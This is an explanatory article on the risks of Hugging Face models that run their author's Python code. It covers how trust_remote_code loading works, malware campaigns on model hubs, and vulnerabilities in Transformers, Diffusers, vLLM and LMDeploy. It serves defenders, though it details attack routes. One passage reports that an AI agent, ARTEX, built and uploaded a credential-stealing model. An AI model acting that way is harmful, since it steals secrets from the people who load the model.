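# Organizational policies for AI models that need custom Python code: banning, copying, reviewing, pinning and waiting

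## How a downloaded model comes to run its author's Python

Many organizations run AI models that someone else trained and published, usually downloading them from a model hub such as Hugging Face. A hub is a website where developers post each model as a repository, which is a folder of files with a recorded history of changes. For most models, the folder holds only data, mainly the trained numbers (the weights) and some settings. Some repositories also hold Python files that the model's author wrote, and the model will not load until the user's machine runs them. This code can do whatever the user's own programs can do, including reading passwords and sending files elsewhere, so organizations need a rule for when to allow it.

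### Why the weights are not enough

A weight file is a long list of numbers in named arrays. To compute an answer from them, a computer also needs instructions for what to multiply with what, and in which order. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a guide to the company's Python library Transformers, distinguishes architectures from checkpoints. People often call both "the model". An architecture is the layers and the operations they perform, and a checkpoint is a set of weights for a given architecture. For example, BERT, an early language model from Google, is an architecture, and google-bert/bert-base-uncased is one checkpoint for it. A company that trains an existing model further on its own documents produces a new checkpoint with the same architecture.

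In Transformers, a configuration file defines attributes such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size. A modeling file contains the code that defines the layers and their mathematics and builds the model from those attributes. The new model has random weights, which the library then replaces with the checkpoint's. If the installed library already contains modeling code for the architecture, the repository doesn't need to supply any.

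A new architecture is different because it can require new code as well as settings. One example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, using the architecture of its slightly older V3 model. Settings can describe part of that architecture. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V3*, the library's page on the model, lists 61 layers and 256 "experts", sub-networks of which the model uses eight for each token (a fragment of text). But V3 also has its own way of computing attention, the operation that relates each token to the others. If a library lacks code for that method, somebody has to write it, because no setting can supply it.

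Without that code, every user would have to rebuild the architecture by hand, as Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, so model authors ship it with the weights. DeepSeek warned on R1's model card, the page that describes the model, that Transformers did not directly support R1 yet. The library gained its own V3 implementation on March 28, 2025, three months after V3's release. Until then, anyone loading R1 through Transformers needed remote code, which is modeling code that comes from the model's repository and not from an installed library.

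### The loading sequence

The user loads a model by calling one function, from_pretrained, with the model's name. That call carries out all the steps below, and the user sees almost none of them. This account is based on two files of the library's source code as they stood in July 2026, Hugging Face's *auto factory* (2021) and Hugging Face's *dynamic module utils* (2021), and uses R1 as the example.

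1. The library downloads config.json, the repository's settings file, and notes which version of the repository it came from.
2. It looks in the settings for an entry called auto_map, which links the library's generic class names to Python classes in the repository. In R1's case AutoConfig leads to the class DeepseekV3Config in configuration_deepseek.py, and AutoModelForCausalLM, the generic class for text generators, leads to DeepseekV3ForCausalLM in modeling_deepseek.py.
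3. It checks the remote-code flag, a setting called trust_remote_code. If the flag is True, loading continues. If it is False and the library has no class of its own for the architecture, loading stops with an error. If the user left the flag unset and the library has no class of its own, a prompt in the terminal asks whether to run the custom code. The default answer is no, and after 15 seconds without a reply the call fails.
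4. It fetches the Python file and any neighboring files that the first one imports. It also checks which outside packages the code needs. If some are missing, it stops and prints a command for installing them.
5. It copies the Python files into a cache folder on the user's disk, under the identifier of the repository version.
6. It imports the file. Python executes the file from top to bottom, and this is the moment at which the author's code first runs.
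7. It takes the class that auto_map referred to and builds the model from it, which runs more of the author's code.
8. It loads the weights into the model.

For R1, the library goes through steps 3 to 6 twice, first for the configuration class and then for the model class. The first DeepSeek file to run is therefore configuration_deepseek.py, which runs before the library opens any weight files.

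Python runs the top-level statements in a configuration file when it imports the file, before anyone has asked for a configuration object. NVIDIA's *configuration_deepseek.py*, the chip maker's copy of the file for its own version of R1, begins with two imports from Transformers, sets up a logger (a tool for printing messages), creates an empty dictionary and then defines DeepseekV3Config, a class that is mostly a list of numbers. The code in R1's file is harmless, but setting up the logger is a function call, and a hostile author could put any other call on that line. Somebody who reads only the class that auto_map refers to will miss it.

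An auto_map reference can begin with the name of a second repository, in which case the library fetches the Python from there. Hugging Face's *Customizing models*, the guide for authors, shows entries in this form. Loading a model can therefore run Python even when the folder with its weights contains none, so anyone reading the code needs to know which repository to look at.

Once the custom code runs, it has the privileges of the account that started the program. It can read the files that account can read, use its credentials and open network connections. Siddiq and colleagues describe this accurately when they write that a payload would have the same privileges as any other local Python process, but elsewhere they write, inaccurately, that the code has "full system privileges". On a researcher's laptop, the code can reach the researcher's personal files and online accounts, and on a shared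 training server it may reach considerably more. None of the five hubs in the study comprehensively isolates custom code during loading. The exposure continues after loading because the author's modeling file also defines the forward method, the computation that runs every time the model processes an input.

Serving engines, the programs that run a model and answer requests to it, can load the author's code the same way. In the documentation for vLLM, a widely used engine, *dynamic module* describes a wrapper around the Transformers function that fetches and imports remote classes.

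### What the flag is supposed to mean

The flag is off by default. According to Hugging Face's *Auto Classes*, users should turn it on only for repositories "you trust and in which you have read the code". The library cannot check whether a user has met either condition, and the flag does not inspect or confine the code it allows to run.

Plenty of users seem not to read it that way. Siddiq and colleagues sorted through more than 600 developer discussions of the flag and its counterpart in PyTorch Hub, and found many people who thought that it merely allowed the library to load metadata. Others confused it with choosing a version of the repository. (The documentation does recommend choosing a fixed version, as an extra precaution on top of the flag.)

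Setting the flag to True permits the repository's code to run and also makes the library use the repository's class when it has one of its own. The only exception is a class that the user has registered by hand, which takes priority over the repository's. Someone who still loads R1 with the flag on, perhaps from an old tutorial, therefore runs DeepSeek's files, although Transformers has had its own V3 code since March 2025. Without the flag, the same call uses the library's version.

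A repository's custom code still counts as remote code after it has been downloaded, so from_pretrained requires the `trust_remote_code` flag even when loading from a local directory. Hugging Face's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`*, a change to the library from June 2026, extended this requirement to custom text-generation procedures, which had until then run from a local folder without the flag.

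### Why safe weight files do not remove the risk

Organizations that address model security have often started with the weight files, because these can be a way to run code. Most of these models use the PyTorch framework, which traditionally saved weights with pickle, a Python format that can execute code as a file is read. Safetensors is a replacement format that avoids this problem, and Transformers loads it instead of pickle when a repository offers both.

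A rule that admits only safetensors files blocks code hidden in the weights, but it doesn't block remote code, which sits next to the weights in plain Python files and runs before the library uses the weights. DeepSeek-R1's repository would pass such a rule. Ma's *Duplicate from deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1*, a copy of the repository, lists 163 safetensors files of weights and, in the same folder, a 199-line configuration_deepseek.py. The original repository's header, shown on the page for jana0010's proposed change *Delete Config.json*, has 11,900 likes and both the "Safetensors" and "custom_code" tags.

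Scanners for weight files also mostly do not examine the Python code that can run at load time. Siddiq and colleagues ran four security tools that work mainly on serialized model files, including PickleScan and ModelScan, over the repositories they had collected. The tools reported nothing in that Python code, but this is therefore no evidence that the code is safe.

### How many models carry such code

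The best available count also comes from Siddiq and colleagues. They started with a published list of the 15 leading hubs and kept the five that were public, let users retrieve information on every repository, worked with standard loading functions and supported custom code. These were Hugging Face, two other general hubs called OpenCSG and ModelScope, and the much smaller OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub.

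The researchers counted a repository as having custom code if it carried the custom_code tag or contained a Python file with a telltale name, such as hubconf.py or a name beginning with "modeling_", "tokenization_" or "configuration_". They counted every repository from OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library.

| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
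|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.74% | 36,697 | 2,107,935 |
| OpenCSG | 3.20% | 6,165 | 192,556 |
| ModelScope | 4.65% | 3,193 | 68,736 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

The repositories with custom code add up to 46,097, though the study gives the total as about 45,000. Both figures include copies. OpenCSG gained 3,863 of its custom-code repositories in August 2024, a spike that Siddiq and colleagues attribute mainly to a new feature for mirroring repositories from other sites. The count is also a better measure of which repositories ship custom code than of which ones need it. R1, for example, still meets the criteria even though Transformers can now load it without DeepSeek's files.

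Much of the Python in these repositories never runs during loading, because authors also upload training scripts, utilities and leftovers. To find the code that could run, the researchers treated files with telltale names as entry points and used a program called JARVIS to trace which functions and modules those files could reach. Of 128,487 Python files, 67,009 (52%) could run at load time with the flag on. This figure is an estimate, because the method traces the code without executing it. It suggests that a reviewer could set aside about half the files in a typical repository, if the tracing is right.

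Many organizations could probably refuse all models that need remote code, since these make up only 1.74% of repositories on Hugging Face. But that share counts every repository equally, so R1, with its thousands of likes, counts as much as an abandoned experiment. A model needs remote code when its architecture is newer than the library's support for it. A team that deploys variants of established models may go a year without needing the flag, while a team that tests new architectures in the week of their release could need it all the time. For the second team, 1.74% is too low an estimate, perhaps by a lot.

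The size of the error is hard to judge because the study does not break its figures down by downloads or by the age of the architecture. It does show that the number of new custom-code repositories on Hugging Face rose from double digits per month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues link the 3,405 repositories of January 2025 to the release of R1, and the April peak to Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3. These links rest on matching dates, and some are weak. Qwen3 came out on April 29, so it can account for only the last two days of that month. The January surge supposedly reflects smaller "distilled" variants of R1, but DeepSeek built its own distilled models on the existing Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 series, which did not need new modeling code. The way loading works is better evidence than these dates that remote code clusters around new architectures.

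### Three ways for hostile code to arrive

Siddiq and colleagues present a threat model with three scenarios in which loading a model runs an attacker's program. They don't estimate how often each one happens.

The simplest attack is a malicious copy. An attacker downloads a good model, alters its Python files and uploads the result under another account as an improved or compatible version. The weights can stay unchanged, so the copy may perform as well as the original in any test of quality. The account name reveals the copy, but an unfamiliar name is easy to overlook among the many legitimate copies and variants that follow every popular release.

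Checking the name does not help against a hijacked account. An attacker who takes over a trusted author's login can change the code in the real repository, which keeps its real download count. Hugging Face gives some organizations a verified badge, but this confirms who owns the account and does not involve an audit of the code. Unless the user has fixed a version, from_pretrained uses the repository's current one, so the next load downloads the altered files. The library logs a warning that it has downloaded new code files and that the user should check them for malicious additions, but it then imports them immediately. On an unattended server, the warning goes into a log that someone may read only after the code has run.

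In the third scenario, the original repository stays clean and the attacker changes the code on its way to the user, in a mirror, a proxy or a cache. An organization that inspects the author's page on the hub will find nothing wrong. If the cache folder on the user's disk already contains a Python file for a given repository version, the library imports that file without replacing it. The library computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the file, but only to decide whether to run it again within the same session, and doesn't compare the hash with anything the author published. An altered file will therefore run at every later load, with or without a network connection. Anyone who can write to the cache folder can run code as the person who loads the model, so the folder needs the same protection as installed software.

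Not every danger requires an attacker. Authors who know little about security can publish unsafe code by accident, and others may exploit it later.

Organizations can choose from four main rules. They can forbid the remote-code flag, copy the modeling code into their own repository and review it before anyone runs it, or pin the exact versions of the code and the weights. They can also wait until Transformers or a serving engine has built-in support for the architecture, which makes the author's Python unnecessary.

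## Banning the remote-code flag

The simplest of these rules forbids loading any model with trust_remote_code set to True. Most models remain usable, but anyone who wants one whose architecture Transformers lacks has to pick another model, wait for the library to add support or ask for an exception.

### Wording the rule

A ban is safer if it requires an explicit False everywhere instead of only forbidding True. If a program leaves the flag unset, a researcher can still let the author's code run by answering yes to the prompt in the terminal. The rule should also mention scripts that people run by hand when following a repository's instructions, since the flag has no effect on those.

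A short version could read like this (the time limits are only examples):

> This rule applies to every laptop, notebook, container and server that loads AI models on our network or with our credentials, including test machines. Every call and launch command must explicitly set `trust_remote_code` to `False`, because enabling the flag lets a stranger's program run with the user's access rights. Users also may not run scripts that come with a model. The head of the machine learning platform team owns this rule. To request an exception, a user must send the owner the model's name, the exact version, the machine it would run on and the reason no supported model will do. The owner and a security engineer decide within five working days. An approved model may run only in isolation, without credentials or network access. Each exception ends after 90 days, or earlier if the library gains support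 for the architecture. This rule lapses on June 30, 2027, unless the owner renews it.

Exceptions have a time limit because the need for remote code often goes away. An exception for DeepSeek-R1, for example, would have been unnecessary after about two months. If the exception had been open-ended, the organization might still be running DeepSeek's files today for no benefit.

The sample rule does not stop a team from copying modeling code into the organization's own package and registering the classes there, because such a model loads without the flag. An organization that also wants to control such copying needs a separate rule for it.

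### Enforcing it

The easiest check runs whenever a developer submits code and rejects any change that contains trust_remote_code=True. People often copy this setting from a model's page, and Siddiq and colleagues note that the code examples on Hugging Face's model cards include no warning about it. A plain text search will find the copied line but miss a flag that comes from a settings file or a variable, or a call that leaves the flag unset. A tool that matches patterns in the code's structure, such as Semgrep, can require every call to from_pretrained to set the flag explicitly to False.

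Neither method covers third-party tools. For example, the conversion script of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, has switched the flag on automatically for some models. Someone who uses such a script may run the model's custom code without having typed the flag. Searching the installed packages for the flag's name will find many of these cases, and the organization can then change the tool or run it in isolation.

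Serving engines have their own switch for remote code. In vLLM it is the launch option --trust-remote-code, so the system that starts the servers can reject any command or settings file that contains it. Siddiq and colleagues found that developers often don't know whether the flag belongs in a command-line argument, in a call to a pipeline (a ready-made function that loads and runs a model) or in the call that loads the model. A check has to cover all three places. Some platforms load models for the user, and an administrator needs to find out whether they enable the flag.

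A build pipeline, the automated process that assembles software for deployment, can load each model once with the flag off and stop the build if loading fails. It is better to discover the failure then than in production, particularly because the cause can be hard to see later. Siddiq and colleagues describe wrappers that do not reliably pass the flag to the library, which leaves developers with silent failures or a model that only partly works.

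An internal mirror, a server from which staff download approved copies of models, can keep the code out altogether. It can reject every repository that has the custom_code tag or contains a Python file. It should also check the configuration for an auto_map entry that points to a second repository. The mirror helps only if the network blocks direct downloads from the public hub, since otherwise anyone in a hurry will bypass it.

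Refusing every repository that contains Python is too broad, though, because it would block R1, which no longer needs its Python files, and models whose only Python is a training script. A mirror could instead delete the Python files and the auto_map entry when a model arrives, then try to load what remains with the flag off. R1 should load, but a model that depends on its author's code will fail. This takes more work to set up than a refusal, but I expect it to considerably reduce unnecessary exception requests.

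All these checks work only if setting the flag to False keeps the model author's code from running. The setting has sometimes failed to do this, as with the flaw described in SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026), so a ban also depends on keeping the library up to date.

### Attacks that a ban would have stopped

In autumn 2026 an attacker uploaded fake versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 models, relying entirely on users to switch on the remote-code flag. The security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report. The attacker disguised the repositories as small test models and targeted people who run models on GPU servers with the platforms Xinference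 and GPUStack.

The most popular of them, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. Some versions also opened a connection that let the attacker control the machine. After complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts involved, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. A later variant could break out of its container and take over the host server.

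By October 28, qwen2-tiny had 28,412 downloads, though this is not a count of infected servers. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000, which would be very little if tens of thousands of GPU servers had been mining. Hugging Face's automatic scanners missed the threat because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, while the harmful behavior was in ordinary Python code.

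A ban would have stopped this campaign and still let the victims use genuine Qwen2 models, which don't need the flag because Transformers has its own code for them. If a model from a long-supported family requires the flag, that is a reason for suspicion.

The same applies to a smaller campaign that the security company JFrog reported on November 24, 2026. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a new account that published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", named after a Meta model that Transformers also supports. The auto_map entry in the upload's configuration pointed to the attacker's Python files. With the flag on, those files collected the passwords and keys stored in the program's environment and the token that identifies the program to Kubernetes, a system for managing containers.

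The code then sent what it found to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A firewall that allows traffic to Hugging Face would have let this through, so ThreatRoundup advises organizations to let their model servers download from the site but not upload to it. This precaution is also useful for any model that runs under an exception.

JFrog concluded that an AI agent called ARTEX had built and uploaded the model. The agent tested the model on its own machine 14 seconds after the upload, and in doing so published its own access keys. Five hours later the same account published a second model, "mistral-7b-utterance", which had no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it, but disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog knew of no real victims. The incident shows that such attacks now take little effort, though it is weak evidence of how much damage they do.

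A ban would have blocked only one of the first model's routes of attack. The attacker had also put the same code into two pickle files, which PyTorch has blocked by default since version 2.6. Another attack was in the model's chat template, the code that formats a conversation into the text the model receives. Transformers restricts what these templates can do, but some serving software does not.

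### Attacks that did not need the flag

Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a repository that briefly topped Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026, shows the limits of a ban more clearly. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its model card almost word for word. The main change was an instruction to download the repository and run a script by hand (start.bat on Windows, loader.py on other systems), which the flag does not control.

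The script first printed fake training output to look like a real loader. It then fetched a command from a public website, which let the attacker change the attack without touching the repository. On Windows, the command led to a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the command failed silently.

The repository collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns. Popularity is therefore a poor reason to grant an exception.

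Two other attacks used the model files. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an earlier fake Qwen2, a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that gave the attacker control of the machine that opened it. It had 108 downloads in three days, and no one has reported a link to the autumn campaign. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads (the "victims" of the title are downloads). The main campaign hid a Windows program at the end of GGUF files, a format llama.cpp uses. A later change to the chat template made the model print a command that would unpack the program.

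The table compares a ban on the flag with a mirror that blocks all repositories containing Python. The answers follow from how each attack worked and from the assumption that staff can download only through the mirror.

| Attack in 2026 | How the code ran | Stopped by a ban? | Stopped by the mirror? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2, March | Pickle file | No | No |
| Privacy-filter, May | User started a script | No | Yes |
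| Fake Qwen2 series, autumn | Remote code | Yes | Yes |
| Fake Llama 3.2, November | Remote code, pickle files or chat template | Remote code only | Yes |
| GGUF files, November | User ran a command that the model printed | No | No |

Security researchers happened to find and publish these cases, which are therefore weak evidence of how common each route is. The cases still suggest that an organization with a ban also needs a rule on weight formats and a warning against running commands from a model or its instructions.

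### Who recommends or imposes a ban

Most published advice stops short of a flat ban. Hugging Face tells users to read the code before enabling the flag, and ThreatRoundup tells them to pin the version as well. Siddiq and colleagues recommend safe defaults, pinned versions and short review checklists to developers, and want hubs to confine custom code by default.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance, urges organizations to check signatures, file hashes and publishers, and to patch outdated components, according to SC Media. Checking where files come from would help against a mirror that serves altered files, but not against an author who signs malicious code or a hijacked account that can still sign.

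OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* lists security requirements that an auditor can test. A ban fits this approach well because an auditor could try to load a harmless model with custom code on a production server and check that loading fails, which is stronger evidence than a signed policy document.

The outright bans that Siddiq and colleagues found come from services that run other people's models. Some leaderboards, which rank models by their test scores, forbid the flag for reasons of fairness, reproducibility or isolation, though the study doesn't name them. Developers also reported that they couldn't deploy a model on managed platforms such as Amazon's SageMaker and Hugging Face's Inference Endpoints, because the platform restricted remote code or had no setting for the flag. A missing setting has the same effect as a ban, even if the platform didn't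 intend one.

Most hubs let anyone upload code. As of October 2025, Hugging Face scanned every upload and displayed warnings, while ModelScope only warned users after the download. OpenMMLab was the exception because its maintainers reviewed each contribution before accepting it. But OpenMMLab is tiny, and its method would be very hard to copy on a hub the size of Hugging Face.

### The precedent of dataset scripts

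Hugging Face has already removed support for remote code from one of its own libraries, Datasets, which loads data for training and testing. A dataset's author used to be able to supply a Python loading script, which the function load_dataset would run on the user's machine. trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* reports that Hugging Face restricted this behavior step by step. In 2025 the company removed loading scripts entirely.

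Users could no longer load datasets that existed only as scripts. Such a script might download files from a university's website, unpack an unusual format and split the records into training and test sets. Somebody now had to do that work once and store the result in a standard format such as Parquet, a common file type for tables. Otherwise, users had to stay on an old version of the library and miss later fixes.

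Doing the same for models would be much more disruptive. A dataset script is no longer needed once its data is in a table, but modeling code computes a new answer for every input, so a stored file of results can't replace it. If Transformers dropped remote code, each new architecture would be unusable through the library until someone wrote built-in support for it. A single organization can accept this because it can make exceptions, but a library with millions of users can't easily accept it.

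### How developers react

Siddiq and colleagues offer the best evidence on what happens when developers run into these restrictions. Their sample of developer discussions has 612 items from Hugging Face's forums, GitHub and Stack Overflow. Two of the researchers judged relevance separately, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. The two had a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, which the researchers call "moderate" agreement (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect).

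The boundary of the sample is somewhat arbitrary. GitHub issues and proposed code changes also make up 519 of the 612 items, so the sample comes mostly from people who had hit a problem or were fixing one. The study is useful for identifying the difficulties that occur, but much less useful for estimating how many developers have them.

Some developers refused to use the flag on principle or because of company policy. Others worked around the restriction by making their own copies of repositories, editing the downloaded files by hand or changing the library's internals so that it no longer required permission. Siddiq and colleagues warn that these workarounds create maintenance problems and leave the security of the result uncertain.

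The last of these workarounds, modifying the library, is probably the worst for an organization with a ban. A modified library can run remote code even when every program that uses it contains `trust_remote_code=False`, so the source-code check passes. Installing Transformers only from an approved package and comparing its files with the official release would catch this. A fast exception procedure makes people less likely to try it.

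Developers who believe the flag only lets the library read metadata will see the ban as bureaucracy and may answer yes to the prompt without thinking, so the sample rule includes a sentence on what the flag does. Other developers in the study knew that the flag involved trust but could not tell which files would run or what would restrict those files. For them, the error message that a ban produces should include the name of the person who can grant an exception.

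## Vulnerabilities that ran code with the flag off

Between December 2025 and June 2026, security databases published nine flaws that let a model author's code run even when the user had not enabled the flag. Two were in Transformers, three in Diffusers (Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio), three in vLLM and one in LMDeploy, another serving engine. Each has a CVE number (an identifier in a public catalog of vulnerabilities) and a severity score between 0 and 10. All nine now have fixes.

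### Settings that led to code

Transformers reads a model's config.json and copies its settings onto an object in memory. Until March 2026 it copied nearly everything, including fields meant only for internal use. One of these, _attn_implementation_internal, selects the software that computes attention. Hugging Face lets people publish such software, called a kernel, as a Python package on its hub. From version 4.56.0 on, if the field contained anything that looked like a repository name, Transformers downloaded the package from that repository and imported it, which ran its code.

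Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated remote code execution in huggingface transformers via config injection* describes this flaw, CVE-2026-4372. An attacker needed one repository containing an ordinary-looking model with one extra line in its settings, and a second containing the malicious package. The victim only had to load the model. The library printed no warning and never checked the flag.

The checks that usually accompany a ban would have missed this. A search of the company's code for trust_remote_code=True would have found nothing, and a mirror that rejects Python files and foreign auto_map entries would have accepted the model because it needed neither. Blocking direct downloads from the hub would have helped by preventing the library from fetching the second repository.

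Hugging Face's developers had partly anticipated the problem. The library removed the internal field when saving settings, and when reading them it replaced the public version of that setting with the caller's choice. But it did not remove the internal field when reading settings, which was the only case an attacker could exploit.

The flaw affects versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, but only when the optional kernels package is installed. The official record, MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), lists all versions before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security's narrower range is more convincing because Pluto identifies the code change that introduced the problem. A scanner that follows the official record will raise some false alarms about older versions.

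Since version 5.3.0, the library has ignored two internal fields by name and required the remote-code flag for any kernel from outside kernels-community, Hugging Face's own collection. Pluto Security would prefer a list of permitted fields, because a list of forbidden ones protects only against the fields somebody thought to include. The flag requirement is probably the more important change, since it applies however the kernel's name reached the library. Kernels from kernels-community still run with the flag off, so even a fixed version can run some Python from the hub.

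CVE-2026-5241 also started in the settings file. LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images, relies on another model to find the points. When Transformers loaded LightGlue, it also had to load the other model's settings and decide whether to allow custom code there. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), Transformers took the answer from the downloaded config.json, so an attacker could write the permission into that file and override the caller's explicit False.

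According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241*, the flaw first appeared in Transformers 4.53.0, the version that introduced LightGlue, and was fixed in 5.5.0. An organization that moved to 5.3.0 in March to fix the attention flaw was still exposed to this one. Avoiding LightGlue was probably not enough either, because the settings file also determines which architecture the library loads, and an attacker could label any upload as LightGlue.

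Red Hat, which sells AI products that include Transformers, rates the flaw 7.7, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rates it 9.6, partly because they disagree on how difficult the attack is. Red Hat offers no workaround that meets its own standards. A mirror could still have caught the attack by rejecting any settings file that sets trust_remote_code to true, because a downloaded file should not grant that permission.

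### How many machines the attention flaw exposed

Pluto Security counts 187 days between the release of Transformers 4.56.0 on August 29, 2025 and the fix on March 4, 2026. Vulnerable versions had about 232 million downloads in that time, roughly 35% of all Transformers downloads.

The 232 million downloads overstate how many machines were exposed, since an automated build system may fetch the same library many times a day. An attack required the kernels package, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, less than 1% of that total. The victim also had to load a malicious model, and Pluto Security reports no case of this.

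Pluto Security argues that these 1.7 million were concentrated on GPU servers, which hold the credentials attackers most want. That is plausible, and copies inside ready-made container images would add to the number. But 1.7 million is a much better starting point than 232 million for estimating how many systems an attacker could have reached.

The slow reaction to the fix is more worrying. Pluto Security reported the flaw on February 23, and the fix came within 10 days, although a bot at the reporting platform huntr had wrongly closed the report as a duplicate. The release notes mentioned "a security vulnerability" in a line about kernels, without a severity or a CVE number. The public CVE record appeared on May 24, 81 days after the fix. Until then, a security team that waits for CVE records had no reason to hurry, though an attacker could work out the flaw from the published code change.

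Fixed versions did not overtake vulnerable ones in weekly downloads until April 5. In late May, people and build systems were still downloading vulnerable versions 7 to 8 million times a week, about 23% of the total. One reason may be that the fix is in the 5.x series, while three of the six most downloaded versions of all time are vulnerable 4.57 releases. Moving to a new major version can break a team's own code. A team that has to wait to upgrade can block this attack by uninstalling the kernels package.

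### A check in the wrong place

Diffusers runs a model through a pipeline, a Python class that calls the model's components in the right order. If a repository supplies its own pipeline, the user has to enable the same remote-code flag as in Transformers. The library first downloads the files and then imports the pipeline's code, but before version 0.38.0 it checked the flag only during the download.

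GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) lists three ways past that check:

- The user loads a model from one repository and a pipeline from another. The library looked for custom code in the model's repository, found none, and ran the code from the other one.
- The model is in a local folder and the pipeline is on the hub. The library had no model to download, so it skipped the download stage and the check with it.
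- The local folder contains custom components of its own. The library skipped the check for the same reason.

In the last case, organizations that copied a model to in-house storage before loading it, which is usually good practice, switched the protection off by doing so. According to Hugging Face, the similar gap in Transformers, for custom text-generation code, arose because the library trusted any folder on the user's machine.

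In the first two cases the user has to name the attacker's repository as the source of the pipeline, perhaps by copying a line from a tutorial. CVE-2026-44827 applied when the user named no pipeline at all. GCVE's *GHSA-J7W6-VPVQ-J3GM* (2026) explains that the library turned the missing value, which Python represents as None, into the file name None.py. If the repository contained a file with that name, the library ran it. The settings could look normal and the model could work as expected, so the only visible sign was the file itself.

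CVE-2026-45804 arose because Diffusers downloaded and checked the settings file, then downloaded the whole repository in a separate request. If an attacker changed the repository in between, the library checked one version and ran another. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026) puts the gap at about half a second. Targeting a specific victim would be nearly impossible, but an attacker who kept changing a popular repository could compromise a few of its many downloaders.

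Naming an exact commit closes this gap, because both requests then fetch the same version. Loading from a local folder also closes it, but made two of the other attacks possible.

Zaban and Shani (2026) published the flaws together as *FaceHugger*. They work at the security company Zafran and found CVE-2026-44827 and CVE-2026-45804, while the GitHub user Vancir reported the three variants of CVE-2026-44513. Zaban and Shani attribute all the flaws to the library splitting a download into two requests and checking only the first. This explains the timing flaw well but does not fit the attacks on models in local folders, where the library skipped that download.

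The advisories more accurately describe CVE-2026-44513 as a misplaced check, CVE-2026-44827 as an error in building a file name and CVE-2026-45804 as a race between two downloads. One repair fixed all three by moving the check into the function that all custom code passes through before it is loaded. In-house loading tools should also check at that point, because a check on arriving files misses any code that reaches the program by another path.

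All versions before 0.38.0 are affected. Zafran reported its two flaws on March 19, 2026, and Hugging Face released the fix six weeks later, on April 30. Zaban and Shani also found a similar race in Transformers, in which an attacker swaps the code after the user has enabled the flag. A ban prevents that attack, but a model running under an exception is still exposed.

### Serving engines that ignored the refusal

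vLLM has to pass on the user's choice about remote code wherever its own code might load a custom class. In less than four months, people found three groups of places where it did not.

The first vulnerability was in vLLM's settings class for one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66448* (2025), this class ran the code that the auto_map entry pointed to, even when the caller had turned the flag off. The entry could point to a second repository, so the repository the user chose could look harmless. vLLM 0.11.1 fixed this.

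A broader flaw arose when vLLM identified a model's architecture. It went through all the model's auto_map entries and loaded the Python code they pointed to without checking the flag. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-22807, lists the affected versions as 0.10.1 up to the fix in 0.14.0. The code ran during server startup, before the server accepted any requests, so restricting who could send requests offered no protection.

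CVE-2026-27893 followed two months later. The files for two models, Nemotron VL and Kimi K2.5, hardcoded trust_remote_code=True, which overrode the user's setting. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) notes that both earlier fixes had left these lines in place because they were in a different part of the code. The advisory covers versions from 0.10.1 up to the fix in 0.18.0, so users who had upgraded promptly after each of the first two advisories were still exposed.

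Debian's *CVE-2026-4944* lists the same two files and the same fixed value, and describes the flaw as an incomplete fix of the earlier two, so CVE-2026-4944 and CVE-2026-27893 appear to be two numbers for the same flaw. A team that tracks only one number could miss a patch filed under the other.

A text search of the installed package would have found the two hardcoded values but not the first two flaws, where the code never checked the flag. For deployments that could not upgrade immediately, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* recommends loading only trusted models and blocking network access to untrusted repositories.

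Organizations can also run vLLM without installing it themselves. NVD's *CVE-2026-27893* lists Red Hat Enterprise Linux AI and Red Hat AI Inference Server among the affected products. A version check on developers' laptops will miss copies like these, which come inside a vendor's container image and are fixed on the vendor's schedule.

Up to version 0.12.3, LMDeploy went further by setting the flag to True in three places with no option to change it, as GitLab's *CVE-2026-46517* (2026) explains. The flaw is also listed as GHSA-9xq9-36w5-q796. The person who reported it later asked readers to treat it as an unsafe default, because LMDeploy loads a repository the user has chosen. The reassessment gave a score of 5.5, though GitLab still lists 7.8.

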